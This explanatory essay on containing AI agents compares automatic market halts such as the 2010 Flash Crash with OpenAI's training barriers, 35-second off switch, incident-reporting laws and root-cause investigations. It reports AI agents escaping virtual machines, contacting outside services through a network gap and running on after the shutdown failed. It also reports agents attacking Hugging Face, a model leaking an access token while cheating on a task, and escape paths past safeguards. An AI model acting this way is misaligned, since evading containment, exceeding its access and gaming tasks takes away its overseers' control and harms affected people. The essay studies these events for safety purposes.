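Separating systems stops a failure in one from reaching the next. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models behind three barriers: restricted software environments, virtual machines, and a network with no internet connection. Its technical report on the Hugging Face incident had concluded that such controls must be independent of one another. OpenAI also has its strongest models search for ways through the barriers. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that these models found ways to escape virtual machines, reach the internet and send messages between isolated tasks. OpenAI can fix the weaknesses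 it finds, but finding several is a reason to expect more.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that building the barriers brought "great cost and delays" to the company's research. In August, a significant amount of work on its next model was still waiting for safer computers.

A second supplier protects a customer best against outages. Suppose a hospital's AI supplier is out of service for 0.1% of the year, or about 9 hours. If a second supplier has equally long but independent outages, the hospital would be without both for about 30 seconds a year. If 5% of each supplier's outages come from a cloud provider they share, the hospital would be without both for about 26 minutes. A second supplier helps less with wrong answers, because accurate models from different companies often make the same mistakes. The hospital also has to reserve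 capacity in advance, because other customers may switch to the same supplier at the same time.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The best-known example of an automatic halt comes from finance. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices were already falling because investors worried about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against further losses. These are futures contracts whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

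The fund company's program was set to sell contracts at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, who use programs to buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding large positions for long. They soon began reselling the contracts, often to each other. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

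This rapid trading increased the volume, so the fund company's program sold faster, even though few lasting buyers remained. If volume rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 40,000, a program set to sell 9% of volume goes from selling 900 a minute to 3,600. The faster selling lowered prices further and led other programs to sell.

By 2:45 p.m. the fund company had sold about 35,000 contracts, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. At 2:45:28 the futures exchange, CME, automatically paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. The pause system was designed to interrupt chains of stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders during the pause, and CME Group (2010) credits this with bringing buyers back. Prices steadied when trading resumed, then rose.

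The fund company's program kept selling until 2:51 p.m. and sold its last 40,000 or so contracts while prices were recovering. The size of the sale can't explain the crash by itself, because the same selling did much more damage when buyers were withdrawing than when they were returning. But some of the damage outlasted the pause. FIA, the futures industry's trade association, reported that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, while the number of waiting orders stayed much lower than before.

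The pause applied only to futures, and a second collapse was starting in individual shares. Many firms' trading programs had stopped because prices had moved beyond the firms' own limits. So few buyers and sellers were left that some shares traded at placeholder prices of a penny or $100,000, which nobody had expected to use. The Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%, then recovered most of the loss within half an hour. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

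The United States already had a rule that stopped all share trading, but only if the Dow fell 10%. In June 2010 regulators added a rule that halted trading in certain large companies' shares for five minutes, on every exchange, if the price moved 10% within five minutes, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes. In 2013 they began replacing these halts with price bands, which block trades too far from a share's recent average price. They also tightened the rule for the whole market. A fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 now stops all trading for 15 minutes, unless it happens near the end of the day, and a fall of 20% stops it until the next day.

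The market-wide rule halted trading on four days in March 2020, and trading resumed each time. Nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without the halts.

### When halts spread the trouble

On 6 May 2010, a pause in futures trading helped end the fall in futures prices by stopping everyone in that market at once and letting orders build up. In the share market, firms stopped their trading programs separately, which worsened the fall because each firm that stopped left fewer buyers for the rest. The head of the Securities and Exchange Commission said that differences in rules between exchanges had made the disruption worse, according to Euromoney's *FX comment*.

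Later rules caused new problems. On 24 August 2015, the new price bands triggered almost 1,300 halts in one day, many of them in funds that hold a collection of shares. Traders struggled to price a fund when some of its shares weren't trading. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Many investors apparently rushed to sell before the second limit, and the market closed early on two of the rule's first four days. China then suspended the rule.

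Halting an AI model could spread disruption in the same way. If a developer stopped a faulty model everywhere at once, all the hospitals that used it for scheduling would lose their schedules. Their backup agents might then flood another supplier with requests. A developer planning a halt therefore also has to know what its customers will do during one.

### What carries over to AI agents

During the Flash Crash, CME's computers interrupted the fall in prices without information about who was selling or why. A company could likewise halt agents that send too many messages, delete too many files or spend too much money. A limit on how many files OpenAI's agents could write to their improvised message board might have interrupted the Hugging Face attack much earlier.

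A market has a public price, but no single number shows whether a group of agents is doing harm. One wrong command can matter more than 10,000 harmless ones, and an agent that knows the limit can stay below it. An exchange also sees every order in its own market, while nobody sees all the messages between different companies' agents.

The length of the pause matters too. Five seconds was enough in 2010 because low prices attracted buyers. A regulators' advisory committee thought the pause had worked but might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. Pausing AI agents doesn't attract anyone who will correct them, and after five seconds they would probably continue with the same plan. People therefore have to find the cause before restarting them, which could take days. A company also can't undo the theft of a patient's records the way exchanges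 could cancel the worst trades.

### OpenAI's 35-second halt

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central off switch now in place on the company's research computers. It stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The switch works on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. This fits Casper and Mindermann's principle of "interruptibility", under which people can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, and the agent can't interfere with the controls.

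An incident on 20 September showed why the design of a shutdown mechanism matters. An OpenAI agent in training used a gap in the system that looks up internet addresses to send a question to an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the agent ran for about another two and a half hours before someone stopped it.

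OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks at two independent layers. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), stopping a model can still take up to 35 seconds because stored permissions let it continue briefly, and OpenAI is trying to reduce this delay to zero.

Faster detection would help more than a faster halt. Suppose a failure doubles in size every 10 minutes, a monitor detects it after 15 minutes, staff take 3 minutes to decide, and the halt takes 35 seconds. By then the failure has grown 3.6-fold. An instant halt would reduce that only to 3.5-fold, while detecting the failure 10 minutes earlier would reduce it to 1.8-fold. A delay as long as the one in September would let the same failure grow more than 100,000-fold. The September incident did not spread like this, but a group of agents could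 cause a failure that does.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as running the models it covers. Monitoring also takes staff time. If a monitor checks 100,000 jobs a day and wrongly flags one in 1,000, staff have 100 false alarms to investigate, which takes 50 hours a day at 30 minutes each. Under OpenAI's August rules for the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the job if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

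If Control Room itself fails, the models stop. That makes sense in a laboratory, where a halt mainly wastes time and money. In a hospital or a power grid, a sudden halt could be as dangerous as the fault, so engineers may need a more gradual response. Casper and Mindermann describe a "containment ladder" from IBM, in which operators first slow an agent down, then cut off sensitive resources, and shut it down completely only in critical cases.

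OpenAI also wants developers to document why training is safe before they continue it. The eventual goal is a safety case, a written, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that it will be difficult to match the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power. A safety case can overlook the same failures as any other assessment. It is more useful for unpredicted failures when its writers must also explain what would limit the damage if they were wrong.

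### Undoing actions and working by hand

Stopping an agent does not reverse its earlier actions. Casper and Mindermann describe proposals for an "undo" function that reverses a group of actions together. For example, if an agent cancelled one flight, booked another and changed a hotel, a person could reverse all three steps instead of only the last.

Some actions can't be undone. One of OpenAI's internal models published a researcher's password-like access token on a public website while trying to cheat on a mathematics task. A company can cancel the token, but it can't take back anything someone has already copied with it. Other agents may also have already acted on an agent's mistake. If one agent misreads a contract and another then bills the customer, correcting the first agent's notes won't withdraw the bill.

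Companies can reduce this problem by asking for human approval before irreversible actions. Asking for approval of every action doesn't work well, because a person who reviews 1,000 actions in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each. Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity both warn of "approval fatigue", in which people stop reading what they approve. Singapore's guidance reserves approval mainly for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and for cases the user has chosen.

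If the agents have to stay off, people must do the work themselves. Skills fade without practice, as the Polish study of bowel examinations suggested, so staff need practice days as well as a written plan. Suppose a bank's agents process 10,000 payments an hour and its staff can process 200. A practice day without agents would force the bank to decide which 2% of payments to handle first, and might reveal that nobody can open the customer list without the agents. Practice days slow ordinary business, so managers may keep postponing them.

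### Reporting incidents

Containment gives a company time to learn from a failure, but other companies benefit only if they hear about it. The main reporting laws differ widely in their deadlines:

| Law | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | Developers of the most advanced models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
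| New York, from January 2027 | Large developers of such models | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The American deadlines start only when a developer learns of the incident. OpenAI discovered its agents' attack on Hugging Face 68 days after their first unauthorised message, so a deadline of 3 days instead of 15 would have made little difference to the total delay. TechSpot reports another case, in which an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on an Australian government health statistics website in June and the authorities heard about it only in September.

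The laws also leave out many near misses. California's definition mostly requires death, injury or a clear increase in catastrophic risk. Companies can voluntarily disclose more, as OpenAI did in September when it described six further incidents while introducing a new internal reporting process (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). But a company that discloses more incidents can look less safe than one that does not disclose them.

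The United Nations panel says that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. Suppose ten companies each have two odd failures caused by the same flaw in a shared tool. Each might dismiss its two cases as coincidence, but someone who saw all 20 would look for a common cause.

In 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching an airport near Washington misunderstood an ambiguous instruction and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crash led the United States to open a confidential reporting system for pilots and others in 1976. It is run by NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, and pilots who report an accidental violation can usually avoid a penalty for it.

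AI has no reporting system with the same reach. California collects reports, but the law only requires it to publish an anonymous summary once a year. A flaw that several companies share could do a lot of damage before then. Publishing the details immediately could help attackers, so an AI reporting system would need a way to warn other developers privately.

### Finding the root cause

The independent investigations that METR has proposed would look for the cause of a failure, which a report of what happened doesn't explain. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the planned remedy would remove the cause. In some cases they might remove part of the training data, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour disappears. Such an experiment could test claims like OpenAI's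 explanation that its agents cooperated because of training in teamwork.

In American aviation, a separate agency investigates accidents, so an airline can't choose which days investigators examine. International rules call for a preliminary report within 30 days and a final one within a year if possible. An AI company may have replaced the model involved by then. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

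Even a long investigation can miss a cause. American regulators spent nearly five months on the Flash Crash and studied data on more than 19 billion traded shares. Their final report didn't mention Navinder Sarao, a London trader who had placed large orders that he planned to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and market manipulation in 2016. Researchers still disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

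Investigators can also be too slow to prevent a repeat. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, but regulators did not ground the aircraft worldwide until after another crashed in Ethiopia less than five months later. OpenAI took a safer approach in this respect in September when it paused training before it had a full explanation, though the pause applied only to its own models.

### Can resilience help with an irreversible catastrophe?

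Resilience doesn't help if the first failure is irreversible. Suppose AI systems have 100 serious failures a year, each leads to an expected total of 20 failures, and one initial failure in 10,000 is an irreversible catastrophe. If better containment reduces the total per initial failure from 20 to 2, it prevents 1,800 failures a year. But the chance of an irreversible first failure stays at about 1% a year, or about 39% over 50 years.

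Many catastrophes would take several steps, and people could interrupt the early ones. An agent trying to spread beyond its developer's control might need to get past a barrier, obtain a password and find other computers to run on. If safeguards had an independent 50% chance of stopping it at each step, it would succeed one time in eight. A developer could build such safeguards without knowing why an agent might try to escape.

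The safeguards may become less effective as agents improve. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI leaves open whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand and plan around them. If an agent found one way past all three barriers, its chance of getting through would rise from one in eight to certainty. Good containment may also encourage companies to take more risks. A company that halves the harm from each failure but deploys four times as many agents could cause twice as much harm.

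Casper and Mindermann acknowledge that their companion report doesn't cover agents that pursue bad goals while working as engineered. It also doesn't cover harms that spread through society to people who had nothing to do with the agent. Work on failures among many agents is less advanced than work on ordinary security, so the practices are least developed for some of the failures that could spread furthest.

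Resilience is still the best answer to failures nobody can predict, provided people can stop or repair them in time. For irreversible actions, protection has to be in place beforehand, through limits on what agents can do without a person's approval. Setting those limits doesn't require a precise forecast. A hospital can forbid agents from deleting its only copy of patient records even if it doesn't know what might lead an agent to try.
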